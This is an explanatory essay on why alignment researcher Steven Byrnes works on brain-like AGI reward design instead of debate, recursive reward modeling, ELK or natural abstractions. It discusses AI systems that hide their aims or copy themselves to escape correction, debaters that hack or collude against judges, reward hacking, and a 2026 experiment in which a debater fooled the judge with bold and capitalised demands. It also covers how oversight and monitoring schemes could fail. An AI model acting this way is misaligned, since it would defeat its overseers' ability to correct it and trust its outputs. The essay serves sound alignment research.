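# Steven Byrnes on why he is not working on debate, recursive reward modeling, ELK or natural abstractions

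## What was Byrnes explaining, and what kind of AI does he assume?

"Why I'm not working on {debate, RRM, ELK, natural abstractions}" is an essay by Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety. It appeared on February 10, 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. Alignment, as Byrnes uses the word, is the problem of building an AI whose motivations are the ones its designers intended. The essay concerns four well-known lines of research and Byrnes's reasons for spending his own time on something else:

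- Debate: AIs argue against each other before a judge, so that people can get correct answers from experts they cannot fully check.
- Recursive reward modeling (RRM): AIs trained on easier tasks help people evaluate AIs on harder ones.
- Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK): researchers look for a way to get a model to report what it knows, even where a human observer would believe something different.
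- Natural abstractions: the hypothesis of John Wentworth, whom Filan (2022) interviewed in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to the same high-level concepts.

The essay got a moderate response. LessWrong's topic page *Debate (AI safety technique)* lists it with 75 points and 19 comments, compared with 111 points and 53 comments for a "rant" by Wentworth against the related idea of splitting hard problems into small ones.

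Byrnes trained as a physicist, with a doctorate from Berkeley and a postdoctoral position at Harvard, and estimates a 90% chance of catastrophe from AI, according to Shapira's interview with him, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. On his forum profile, Byrnes describes himself as a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit institute, specializing in brain algorithms. That specialty is unusual in AI alignment and explains a good deal about his choice of agenda.

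Byrnes was explaining his own choice of research, and his general view of the field leans toward thinking that somebody should work on debate. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can work out new things and carry out large projects by itself. He divides the algorithms that might lead to AGI into three groups: brain-like ones, ones that resemble today's deep neural networks, and everything else. He thinks all three are likely enough to deserve safety research now, and he is glad that other people cover the two he mostly leaves alone. He focuses on brain-like AGI, and he puts the chance that AGI will be similar enough to the brain for his work to apply at well over 50%.

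A choice like Byrnes's depends on what kind of AI he expects and which methods he thinks would work on it. A reader can accept one belief and reject the other. For example, someone who expects AGI to grow out of language models could agree with everything Byrnes says about brain-like systems and still have good reason to work on debate.

### A learner with a reward function

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical system that runs learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. It need not have human values, and Byrnes does not recommend building it. He calls it "a threat model, not a plan". His fullest account of it is a fifteen-post series, "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety," first published in 2022 and revised in 2026. The announcement of the revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes the brain as running a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that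 nobody has yet invented in software. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions. "Model-based" means the system also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan.

The design has four parts. The world-model is a store of concepts and predictions, learned by predicting the next sensory input. It starts out empty, like an untrained neural network, and nobody labels what accumulates in it. A thought generator draws on the world-model to produce thoughts, including plans. A value function, also learned, rates each thought as attractive or unattractive. The reward function is not learned. In people, Byrnes argues, evolution put it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. In an AGI, the programmers could write whatever reward function they liked into the source code.

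A child tastes candy for the first time. The reward function registers the sweetness as good. The world-model records what candy looks like and where the household keeps it. The value function changes so that the thought of eating candy is attractive from then on, even before the child tastes any. Some weeks later, the candy is in a locked cabinet.

In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, a running page of short notes, Byrnes imagines thinking that he will pick the lock and take the candy. His world-model supplies the factual part of that thought, which is whether the lock will open and he will get the candy. He can't make himself expect success if his understanding of locks implies that he will fail. His value function supplies the other part, which is whether such an outcome is worth having. Because the thought already includes its expected outcome, the value function only has to rate the whole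 thought as good or bad. Byrnes offers the example in response to the worry that a simple value function would be very bad at judging which abstract plans will work.

In the example, reinforcement selects which thoughts the child keeps thinking, as well as which movements the child makes. Byrnes calls this "RL-on-thoughts" in a comment on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, and much of his objection to debate depends on it.

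Byrnes claims that the cortex, along with several other large parts of the brain, learns from scratch, but he acknowledges that neuroscientists are divided. He says many modelers in the "connectionist" tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, agree with him, as do, probably, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, disagree because they think evolution built specialized knowledge into the cortex. So do those who speak of "evolutionary pretraining," the idea that the cortex resembles a network that evolution has already trained. The brain's plasticity doesn't settle the question, because plasticity only means that something in the brain changes durably. Byrnes points out that even the line of code a=a+1 changes a variable without any learning.

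The dispute has only a limited effect on his threat model, because programmers can build a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing whether or not the cortex does. But if Pinker is right, the brain would not be proof that such a system can reach general intelligence.

### Why he sets it apart from language models

Large language models (LLMs) are also learned systems full of unlabeled concepts, but Byrnes puts them in a different class because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. An LLM trains on text that people wrote and learns to produce what a person would have written next. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and considers it unlike anything in biology. A child who watches an adult pick a lock will pick locks herself only if she wants to, which depends on her value function.

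Byrnes thinks imitation explains both why LLMs mostly behave well and why their abilities are limited. A system that reproduces human behavior will mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, because people mostly do, but it will struggle to figure things out far beyond what people have already written down. As a test, he asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company, and grow it over the years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. He says today's LLMs fall "wildly, comically short." He also says that billions of LLMs could not develop language, science and a world economy with nobody to copy from, as billions of people did over thousands of years, because an LLM cannot invent language unless its training data already contain some.

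Nobody has run that experiment, and the claim depends heavily on the word "overwhelmingly". Developers now also train LLMs by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, which is a step toward the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* discusses this as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning choice guided by future outcomes. How thin the layer is, and whether it stays thin, are empirical questions whose answers could change from one model to the next. When somebody compared recent machine results with how human mathematics progresses, Byrnes replied that the machine had relied on Lean, a proof-checking program, to tell which proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. That is a real difference in how the learning works, but it is weaker evidence about how far the learning can go.

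Byrnes's claim that brain-like AGI would be more capable is partly true by definition, because he defines these algorithms as able to do every intelligent thing that people, and whole societies of people, can do. The substantive claim is that someone will find such an algorithm. He is deliberately vague about when, suggesting 5 to 25 years but allowing that it could take more or less time. He expects that once this kind of AI does anything importantly useful, getting to full superintelligence will take perhaps dozens or hundreds of person-years of research. If so, there would be little time to work out safety methods after the design is known, so he argues for starting before it exists.

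### From reward to motive

Byrnes thinks that no one knows what code programmers should write in the reward slot, even if they have the rest of the design, and that the wrong code would produce an AGI callously indifferent to whether people live or die. He means "indifferent" literally, and he expects a brain-like AGI to want things in the same everyday sense that a person wants to get out of debt.

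He splits the difficulty into "outer alignment", where the reward function's scores must agree with what the designers want, and "inner alignment", where the learned value function's judgments must agree with the eventual reward. Either can fail without the other. If the designers want happy customers but reward the system for candy sold, outer alignment fails even if the system learns to predict that reward accurately. Even if the reward function is perfect, the value function may still rate the wrong plans highly, because it judges them before the reward arrives.

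Byrnes argues that an AI will not develop good motives on its own. His example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. If its reward is zero in every situation, it will produce random outputs forever; "it won't start fighting for justice." Byrnes holds that people's compassion and sense of justice likewise come, directly or indirectly, from innate drives. He cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociality, and others that control aggression. He expects human friendship to have a similar basis, but this is not an established finding.

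Engineers routinely deal with a badly behaved agent by switching it off, adjusting the reward and training it again. Byrnes agrees that this works and will keep working for a while, but he thinks it fails once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers as a possible obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an AGI that expects correction could hide its aims or copy itself elsewhere. The argument requires the AGI to care about how the world will be weeks or months ahead, and Byrnes concedes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that not every motivation is like that. People have a mixture of such preferences and others, and they still built civilization. Byrnes thinks an AGI might have a safe mixture too, but that nobody has shown how to produce one. An AGI with no long-range preferences would get little done, and a less careful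 competitor would overtake it.

Byrnes also doesn't expect a good upbringing to give an AGI lasting good motives. A brain-like AGI keeps learning after release, so the programmers control only its "childhood environment." He starts by assuming that they should mostly disregard that environment, because an AGI that has been out in the world for a long time will settle into whatever suits its reward function and the real world. He compares this to grown children who move to a distant city and drop their parents' habits. The comparison is weak evidence about machines, and many grown children keep those habits.

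The remaining hope is to read the AGI's motives directly from its world-model, and Byrnes supports that research as one part of a plan. But a person might not understand a given entry at all, such as one for any of the thousands of unspoken tricks a charismatic salesperson uses. There would also be millions of entries, and they would keep changing. A firm that paused its AGI to study them would lose ground to a firm that didn't, and better tools would help with that only if they were fast.

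The core of this account predates the 2023 essay, because the 2022 series already described the danger of an AI that satisfies its specification through a loophole, but much of the surrounding argument is newer. Byrnes recalls that in 2022 he hardly needed to defend the point about loopholes, because everyone in AI had seen it happen. Then chatbots made common-sense obedience look like a solved problem, and he added a reply in the 2026 revision. He also added passages on interpretability, the debugging loop and the real world as a training environment, and rewrote his discussion of when an AGI would seek power. In an earlier round of edits, he had changed where he drew the boundary between the learning and innate parts of the brain and dropped several speculative hypotheses about neuroscience. His detailed case about LLMs is therefore not evidence of what he argued in February 2023.

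### The work he chose instead

Byrnes's main project is to reverse-engineer human social instincts. If motives come from the reward function, it makes sense to study the human one, the only one known to produce creatures that often care about each other. Social instincts are harder to explain than a taste for sweetness, because a reward for sweetness can start from a signal on the tongue, but no sense organ detects a friend in trouble. That knowledge is in the learned world-model, among millions of unlabeled concepts, and the hypothalamus has no built-in way to identify the relevant ones.

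In 2024, Byrnes sketched an answer based on an innate signal tied to thinking about another person. He has since renamed it the "social attention reflex," by analogy with the reflex that turns a person's head toward a loud noise. Such reflexes are fast, brief and involuntary, and they change both attention and innate signals like pleasure and arousal. If something like this exists, evolution produced a way to attach reward to a concept that it could not label in advance, and programmers might copy the method.

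Programmers would have to copy human instincts selectively, because those instincts produce cruelty as well as kindness. Byrnes describes a spectrum of attitudes toward other people, from compassion through callous indifference to pleasure in their pain. Programmers might also aim for something other than a humanlike character. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he distinguishes "social-instinct AGI," which would have drives like ours, from "controlled AGI," whose motives the designers would try to set more directly.

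The second strand of his program, the design of reward functions in general, is a recent addition. Byrnes complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared more about how to maximize a reward than about what the reward should be. Their few ideas include rewarding curiosity, giving partial credit along the way to a goal, and inferring a reward from someone's behavior. He wants dozens more, partly because he thinks the field still lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work. In 2025 he argued that reward function design should be its own field. In the 2026 revision he added it to his list of recommended research programs, with four stars out of five, or five for work aimed directly at alignment.

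## Why does he pass over debate and recursive reward modeling?

Debate and recursive reward modeling (RRM) are both ways of scoring work that people can't fully check, so someone designing a reward function could consider using either one. Byrnes's objections mostly concern what a capable AI comes to want after training on those scores.

### How the two schemes work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the more true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on vacation. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited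 passport takes only two weeks. The argument has narrowed to a fact that is easy to look up, so the person doesn't have to compare every destination in the world.

The scheme depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time can check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP, such as a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class. They also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false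 one.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed RRM later the same year. It extends ordinary reward modeling, in which people rate an AI's behavior, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the predictions serve as the reward. That works only if people can tell good behavior from bad. Leike and colleagues give the example of training an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading a novel for every rating would take too long, so the developers first train simpler assistants that help the user rate it by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar, and reporting on the characters and the prose. The developers also train each assistant by reward modeling, on a task that is easier to judge, and can repeat the process for harder and harder tasks. Mistakes in the early assistants could carry over into the later ones.

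### A debater that plans to win

Byrnes's earliest post in LessWrong's list on debate dates from August 2020. He set out a specific objection in early 2022, about a year before the essay, in comments under a published conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers catastrophe from AI nearly certain by default. Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had described one way it might not happen. In his story, developers make AIs more capable and train them by debate, without any tools for inspecting their thoughts. The AIs happen to become good enough to solve alignment, or to help set up lasting regulation of AI, before they start looking for ways to seize power. Shah described this as humanity taking an enormous risk without justification and surviving anyway, and he wasn't recommending it.

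Byrnes replied that if the debaters are trying to win, and reinforcement has shaped their thoughts as well as their words (his "RL-on-thoughts"), they will in all likelihood think of breaking out of their computer and hacking the judge or the other debater, since that is also a way to win. If they don't plan like this, he said, they probably won't be capable of anything "pivotal," meaning big enough to change humanity's prospects with AI.

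Shah doubted the claim about weak debaters. He pointed out that humans are very capable, yet they don't "try" to win debates in a sense so strong that it includes taking over the world. Byrnes conceded that he had presented a false dichotomy. An AI could be trying to "win the debate while following the spirit of the debate rules," and it could be arbitrarily clever in how it did so. He still held that a sufficiently capable AI must be trying to do *something*, but this much weaker claim leaves open whether training by debate would give the AI a dangerous aim or a harmless one.

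Byrnes then argued that the aim would probably be dangerous. He assumed an AI that learns by model-based reinforcement learning, which puts it very roughly in the same category as people. People care about things that have some connection to their innate reward function, such as food and other people's approval. They are indifferent to almost everything else, such as whether the pebbles on a sidewalk are an even or an odd number of centimeters apart, unless it becomes useful for something they already care about. In a simple debate setup, Byrnes said, the reward function rewards some aspect of winning and neither rewards nor penalizes taking over the world. The AI would therefore be as indifferent to taking over the world as people are to the pebbles, until it noticed that taking over would get it more of whatever it liked about winning.

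Byrnes put the chance of a destructive motive at more than 50%. He said he might go as high as 80% or 90% before he would "start shrugging." Shah answered that 50% seemed plausible for the story he had told, and that his own figure might be 30% but was very unstable. He added that they didn't disagree much.

The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the one from liking winning to wanting power. He admits that it would be at least somewhat random which aspect of winning the AI came to value. If it valued the judge's verdict, it could guarantee favorable verdicts by controlling the judge. If it valued finding the flaw in an argument, power would help less, and a world without opponents might even be worse for it. Byrnes thinks most of the possibilities favor seizing power, but this is a judgment, and he gives no way to count them. His pebble analogy does establish the narrower point that a reward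 for winning gives the AI no reason to find a takeover repugnant. Most people do find it repugnant, which Byrnes attributes to their social instincts.

He also limited the argument to the most straightforward version of debate. He said it was a separate question whether developers could push the probability of a destructive motive much lower, "even towards zero," by adding measures aimed directly at the AI's motivations. This concession fits his choice of work, since he is trying to invent such measures. The 2022 argument therefore gives no reason to abandon debate as part of a larger plan.

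### How much trying is too much?

Part of the disagreement came from the word "trying." Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tried to clear it up with an example. He imagined himself on a television debate about gun control, with a $1,000 prize, when his opponent says that guns don't kill people, people kill people. Bensinger described four ways he might respond:

- He blurts out an insult, because he has heard the slogan a thousand times and it makes him angry.
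- He remembers the prize, considers what might persuade a conservative judge, rejects a few weak replies, and settles on a decent one when he gets tired.
- He realizes that a live broadcast is worth far more than $1,000 and thinks about promoting his business to the audience, or making a deal with his opponent or the producers.
- He has no time for the question, because he is building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun to make the future go well.

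Bensinger held that these cases lie on a continuum. Everyone on the list except the man who blurts is searching for a strategy to get what he wants, and even an angry outburst takes some creative search to produce the words. The cases differ in how many kinds of strategy each person considers and how efficiently he finds the best one. Bensinger asked how developers would limit an AI's search so that it looks for good replies and never thinks of hijacking the broadcast.

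Shah agreed about the continuum but did not think an AI had to move along it as it became more capable. An AI could get better at searching among possible replies, through better-tuned intuitions, without starting to consider other kinds of plan. His example was a person who reaches into a transparent pipe for a sandwich by reflex, without consciously working out how. Another commenter objected that people already search for good replies and still can't carry out pivotal acts, so a system that could must be running a stronger search. Shah accepted that one person reasoning at a human level is not enough. He still thought the extra power was more likely to come from a more efficient search than from a broader one, and he expected the result to look more like a collection of specialized services than a single dominant superintelligence.

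Neither side had evidence that could settle this. Shah offered his picture as a possibility he couldn't rule out. That is a reasonable reply to Yudkowsky, who claimed near-certainty, but a weaker one to Byrnes, who claimed only that the bad outcome was more likely than not. Shah's distinction is also easier to believe of an AI that only answers questions than of one that can run a company autonomously, which is Byrnes's test for AGI. An AI running a company would need to consider a very wide range of plans.

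The distinction also matters because, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, even in theory a debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs do all they can to win. If they would rather cooperate than compete, they can collude to fool the judge. So the designers need debaters that search as hard as possible for arguments and don't search at all for ways around the debate. Wanting to win "in the spirit of the rules" is the right motive for such a debater, but the designers still have to find a way to give an AI that motive.

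### Who supervises the supervisors?

RRM depends on weaker AIs that people already trust. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes objects to what he calls "amplified oversight," the broader family of methods that use such AIs to oversee stronger ones. He wrote this two years after the essay, and his objection concerns brain-like AGI.

His first objection is that there is no trustworthy AI to start from. He considers today's large language models "basically fine" but doubts that they are competent enough to make a huge difference. He expects more powerful kinds of AI later, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy. RRM addresses this problem for language models by training its first assistants with direct human feedback on easy tasks. That works less well if an AI may behave nicely on those tasks only because it expects to be caught otherwise.

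Even if someone had a trustworthy supervisor, which Byrnes calls AI-level-6, he would gradually stop trusting it once it was in charge of a more capable AI-level-7. As the stronger system learns, it develops new concepts and notices new options. The supervisor has to learn the same concepts to follow what is happening, and Byrnes argues that this could change its motives too. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an accountant can learn how fraud works without becoming a fraudster. But his objection requires only that the supervisor's motives could change, since the plan relies on it staying trustworthy while it learns.

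His best objection is to the idea, common among supporters of amplified oversight, that a slower supervisor can keep up with a stronger AI by checking a small sample of its decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. Each decision rests on everything the AI has learned about that business, so a supervisor can't judge one in isolation. It would first have to repeat most of the six months of work. Checking one decision in a thousand would then take almost as much work as checking them all.

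How far this applies depends on the task. A reader can judge a novel without having watched the author write it, and an engineer can test a chip without knowing how the designer arrived at the layout. Leike and colleagues designed RRM around tasks like these, where the finished product contains most of what the evaluator needs. The company is different because the reasons for a decision may lie in hundreds of earlier conversations and failed experiments. An overseer could follow the project from the first day, but it would then need to learn nearly as much as the AI it was overseeing, so the arrangement would save less work.

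Byrnes also explains why he wouldn't use a learned model of human ratings as the reward for a brain-like AGI, which is the basic ingredient of RRM. Developers of language models often add a penalty that stops training from moving the model too far from its original, imitative behavior. Without this penalty, the model finds harmless nonsense that the reward model scores highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI couldn't learn to do anything useful under the same penalty, because it has no imitative behavior to fall back on. It would have to optimize hard against the reward model, and it would be competent enough to make real plans that exploit the reward model's errors.

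A more accurate reward model would reduce those errors. Byrnes thinks one ambiguity would remain, however, because punishing bad behavior whenever an evaluator detects it is equally consistent with "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things." He expects the AI to learn the second lesson. The same problem arises with a debate judge who sees only what the debaters choose to show.

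### What newer results test

Much of the later research on debate has tried to make the judge's verdict more reliable. A major obstacle has been obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in a December 2020 LessWrong post. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, with at least one error that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show the judge why.

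Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in June 2025, changes the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability, so it no longer has to locate the error. The prover must then say whether particular estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the disputed claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the smaller probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. The proof covers only strategies within the game, which don't include hacking the judge's computer, so it doesn't address Byrnes's premise about motives.

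Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had come closer to that premise a month earlier. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, for an AI doing research inside an AI company. They were concerned that the AI might sabotage the research, for example by producing deliberately false results. Their argument depends on four claims: that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that the setting where it is used can tolerate some errors. They presented these as a program for further research. One gap is that nothing yet guarantees the AI will explore its options properly during training. An AI that deliberately avoids certain strategies could prevent training from correcting them.

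Byrnes argues against inferring that an AI is honest from its skill at debate. An AI that is honest because honesty wins debates might stop being honest when it finds another way to win. To contain such changes, the safety case relies on continuing to train the AI during use and restricting it to settings where occasional errors do little damage. These measures would help against a gradual decline in honesty, but not much if an AI copied itself to an outside computer because, as Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2*, correcting its values afterwards would be too late.

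In the most informative experiment, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind trained language models through debate in 2026. They used competition mathematics problems with known answers so they could measure accuracy independently of the judge. A model called Alice proposed a solution and another called Bob criticized it. The judge, also a language model, read the whole exchange and decided whether Alice was right, and its decision was the training reward. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice alone, with the judge scoring her solution directly. They planned to use only Alice's first answer in deployment, so Bob was there only to improve her training.

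When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose only briefly and then fell. She had learned to fool the judge, and this happened in every version of the setup the researchers tried. With Bob criticizing her, accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. If those figures were 60% and 80%, for instance, debate would reach 69%.

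Bob pointed out real mistakes, but he also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution because of some "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw." The researchers had to limit the length of his visible criticisms because, in preliminary runs without a limit, he fooled the judge so well that accuracy collapsed. The limit may have kept him from explaining some real errors.

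The 45% figure shows that an opponent can improve the feedback from a flawed judge, at least in mathematics, as debate's supporters had hoped. Bob's behavior is slight evidence about motives. Reinforcement for winning produced whatever won, including tricks unrelated to the mathematics, as Byrnes would predict. But Bob could only write text for a judge to read, so his capital letters don't show whether a more capable debater would look for a way out of the debate. A model can also acquire a habit of writing in capitals without planning anything.

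Brown-Cohen and Kenton offer a reason to think that better feedback could also improve motives. If a coding agent is repeatedly rewarded for tampering with its tests, it may learn that the ends justify the means. A debate that exposed the tampering would stop training from teaching that lesson. This is the most promising reply to Byrnes because it connects the accuracy of the reward with what the AI comes to want. But the experiment didn't test this idea, because the researchers measured whether the trained models answered mathematics problems correctly, not how they behaved elsewhere. They also assume that the AIs start out well-behaved enough not to collude. That is a fair assumption for many language models, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to make it true of a brain-like AGI.

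Debate doesn't have to work for arbitrarily capable AIs to be worth studying, because it could be enough to produce one AI that is safe and able to solve alignment for its successors. Shah described a scenario like this and insisted that the limited window was essential to it. But it is hard to know when the window closes, because accuracy on mathematics problems could keep improving right up to the point where a debater first considers attacking the judge. Researchers would need some other measurement to detect the danger.

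## Why does he pass over ELK and natural abstractions?

A debater's plan to attack the judge would presumably appear in its world-model before the attack, so a developer who could read the debater's thoughts wouldn't have to wait for its accuracy to fall. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get this kind of information out of an AI, and natural abstractions, if they exist, would make the information easier for people to understand.

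Byrnes also wants to know what an AGI is thinking. In *Brain-like AGI Safety*, an October 2022 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, he said that what people really want is to understand an AGI's thinking in full detail. But he sees the main danger in what an AGI wants, and knowing what it thinks doesn't settle that.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano founded, set out ELK in a 2021 report. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. The AI's predictor takes the current camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. The owners could then choose actions predicted to lead to footage of the diamond safely in its place.

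A thief could defeat this by putting a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect. But the predictor may have modeled the thief, the screen and the empty pedestal to work out what the camera would show. It would then contain the information the owners want, in a form they can't read.

ARC imagines training a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply answers for many cases they understand, and training adjusts the reporter until it agrees with them. Two very different reporters would pass:

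- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

Whenever people label a case correctly, both reporters give the same answer, so training doesn't favor the translator. The reporters disagree about the vault with the screen in it, where the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. People can't label that case correctly, because the footage would fool them too.

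Better labels don't remove the ambiguity. The owners could install more cameras, or use debate to help people judge harder cases, but the human simulator would then simulate a better-informed person, and a thief who could fool that person would still succeed. ARC also considered favoring simpler reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a human. Translation may be easy if the predictor represents the world in terms of diamonds and pedestals. But if it uses atoms, or concepts people have no words for, a translator could be more complicated than a model of a human viewer. ARC calls the problem of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones "ontology identification."

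ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. A reporter could therefore fail ARC's standard and still be useful on the AIs people actually build.

### Which details matter from far away?

Wentworth's hypothesis starts from the fact that most details have no effect at a distance. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse and a cat. The effects of the cat's individual hairs moving are soon lost in noise, so tracking them wouldn't help the mouse predict anything that matters to it. Tracking the cat's position and direction of movement would help, and it would also help animals with many other goals. An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary of the facts about one part of the world that are relevant to distant parts. If physics determines which facts those are,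 a mouse, a person and an AI should all arrive at something like the concept of a cat.

The vault's predictor would then have something like the concept of a diamond. A translator would only have to find that concept, which might be simpler than simulating a human viewer. If so, ARC's preference for simple reporters might select the honest one.

Wentworth and David Lorell made part of this precise in a 2025 paper on "natural latents." Consider sealed boxes of gas that differ only in temperature. Let X₁ be the state of the left half of a box, X₂ the state of the right half, and T the temperature. T is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

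- Mediation: once T is known, the left half gives no further information about the right half. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) P(X₂ | T).
- Redundancy: either half alone is enough to work out T.

Suppose another mind makes the same predictions about the gas but explains them with a different hidden variable, B, which also meets the mediation condition. If B left the temperature uncertain, that mind could measure the left half, work out the temperature, and learn something new about the right half. Mediation rules this out, so B must determine the temperature, however strange B is in other ways. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so the conclusion does too.

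This is a real result about translation between minds, but it guarantees only that the temperature can be computed from B. It gives no method for finding the temperature inside a neural network, which is the reporter's job. Chan, Lang and Jenner had similarly complained that Wentworth's earlier theorems did not cover how a mind would encode its abstractions. They also objected that his definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred division. For example, nobody's senses deliver data that mixes five distant patches of space.

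That reply works well for gases and cats but less well for justice, because the human concept of justice probably depends on human social instincts and the evolutionary history behind them. An AI could learn to predict how people use the word without necessarily finding the concept useful for anything else. This matters for alignment because designers would want an AI to care about some things that are much more like justice than like a diamond.

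There is some evidence that machines arrive at human concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention image generators with internal representations of trees, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program in which researchers found human chess concepts. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it can't have copied those concepts from people. But its whole world is a board and a set of rules, which human players share. Minds with different senses may converge less. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this objection with the example of color and black-and-white cameras, since a system that never receives color has no reason to form concepts of it. The objection is weak in the case of the vault, where the AI sees everything its owners see.

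A more serious doubt is that convergence may not last as AIs improve. A predictor with unlimited computing power could do best by simulating every molecule, so it would not need summaries. As models grow, human concepts might therefore become easier to find up to a point and then harder. Experiments on today's models can't show whether dangerous AIs would fall before or after that point.

### Understanding a goal without wanting it

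Byrnes uses evolution to distinguish knowledge from motivation. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes. Many people now understand that this process produced them, yet they don't make passing on their genes their goal. So a learning system can understand exactly what its training rewarded and still have a different goal.

The same thing could happen in the vault. Suppose someone solves ELK and gives the guard a perfect reporter. The guard plans to sell the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. When the owners ask where the diamond will be tomorrow, the reporter truthfully answers that it will be gone. The owners can reject the plan, which is a large gain. But the guard still wants whatever made the sale attractive, and it will look for another way to get it.

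Byrnes described his main worry to a commenter who hoped to design a world-model guaranteed not to contain dangerous minds. Byrnes considers the risk of such a mind very low. He is much more concerned that the world-model, the planner and the value function will all operate normally and together produce a plan to wipe out humanity, because something in the world-model was "flagged as desirable" when it shouldn't have been. Reading the world-model is part of the difficulty. Another part is that the AGI will have to judge plans that take it into situations unlike any it has experienced, a problem he calls "concept extrapolation."

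The view has consequences for ELK and natural abstractions, although he wasn't discussing either. ELK could succeed completely and still leave much of his problem unsolved, because it would make the world-model readable but wouldn't determine which of its contents the AGI should want. He also has reason to expect trouble in practice, because he doubts whether people could keep up with millions of changing entries. That doubt is about speed and effort, and wouldn't show that ELK is impossible.

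Byrnes implies that he can start work without first settling the question of natural abstractions. He told the commenter that someone who wants to work on wrongly flagged concepts doesn't need to "understand intelligence" first and can assume the world-model is a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities) "or whatever." Developers could also check which concepts an AGI had formed after building it, though waiting until then is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's own argument for doing safety work before the design exists.

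Neither objection depends on other people being better suited to these agendas. But Byrnes specializes in brain algorithms, which gives him an obvious advantage in studying human instincts. That advantage could justify his choice even if ELK were equally promising.

### Would a good reporter improve motives?

Besides raising an alarm, the reporter could feed its answers into the reward function, so that the guard AI would be rewarded for keeping the diamond and not for producing footage of one. This would weaken Byrnes's "don't get caught" objection to learned reward models. If the reporter detected all misbehavior, the AI could avoid getting caught only by behaving well, at least until it found a way to interfere with the reporter.

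ELK is closer to Byrnes's own project than his decision not to work on it suggests. A working reporter would solve the engineering version of his puzzle about social instincts, because programmers could ask it whether someone was in distress and base a reward on the answer. If Byrnes is right about the brain, some solution to his puzzle has already evolved, whereas ARC can't be sure that its worst-case problem has a solution.

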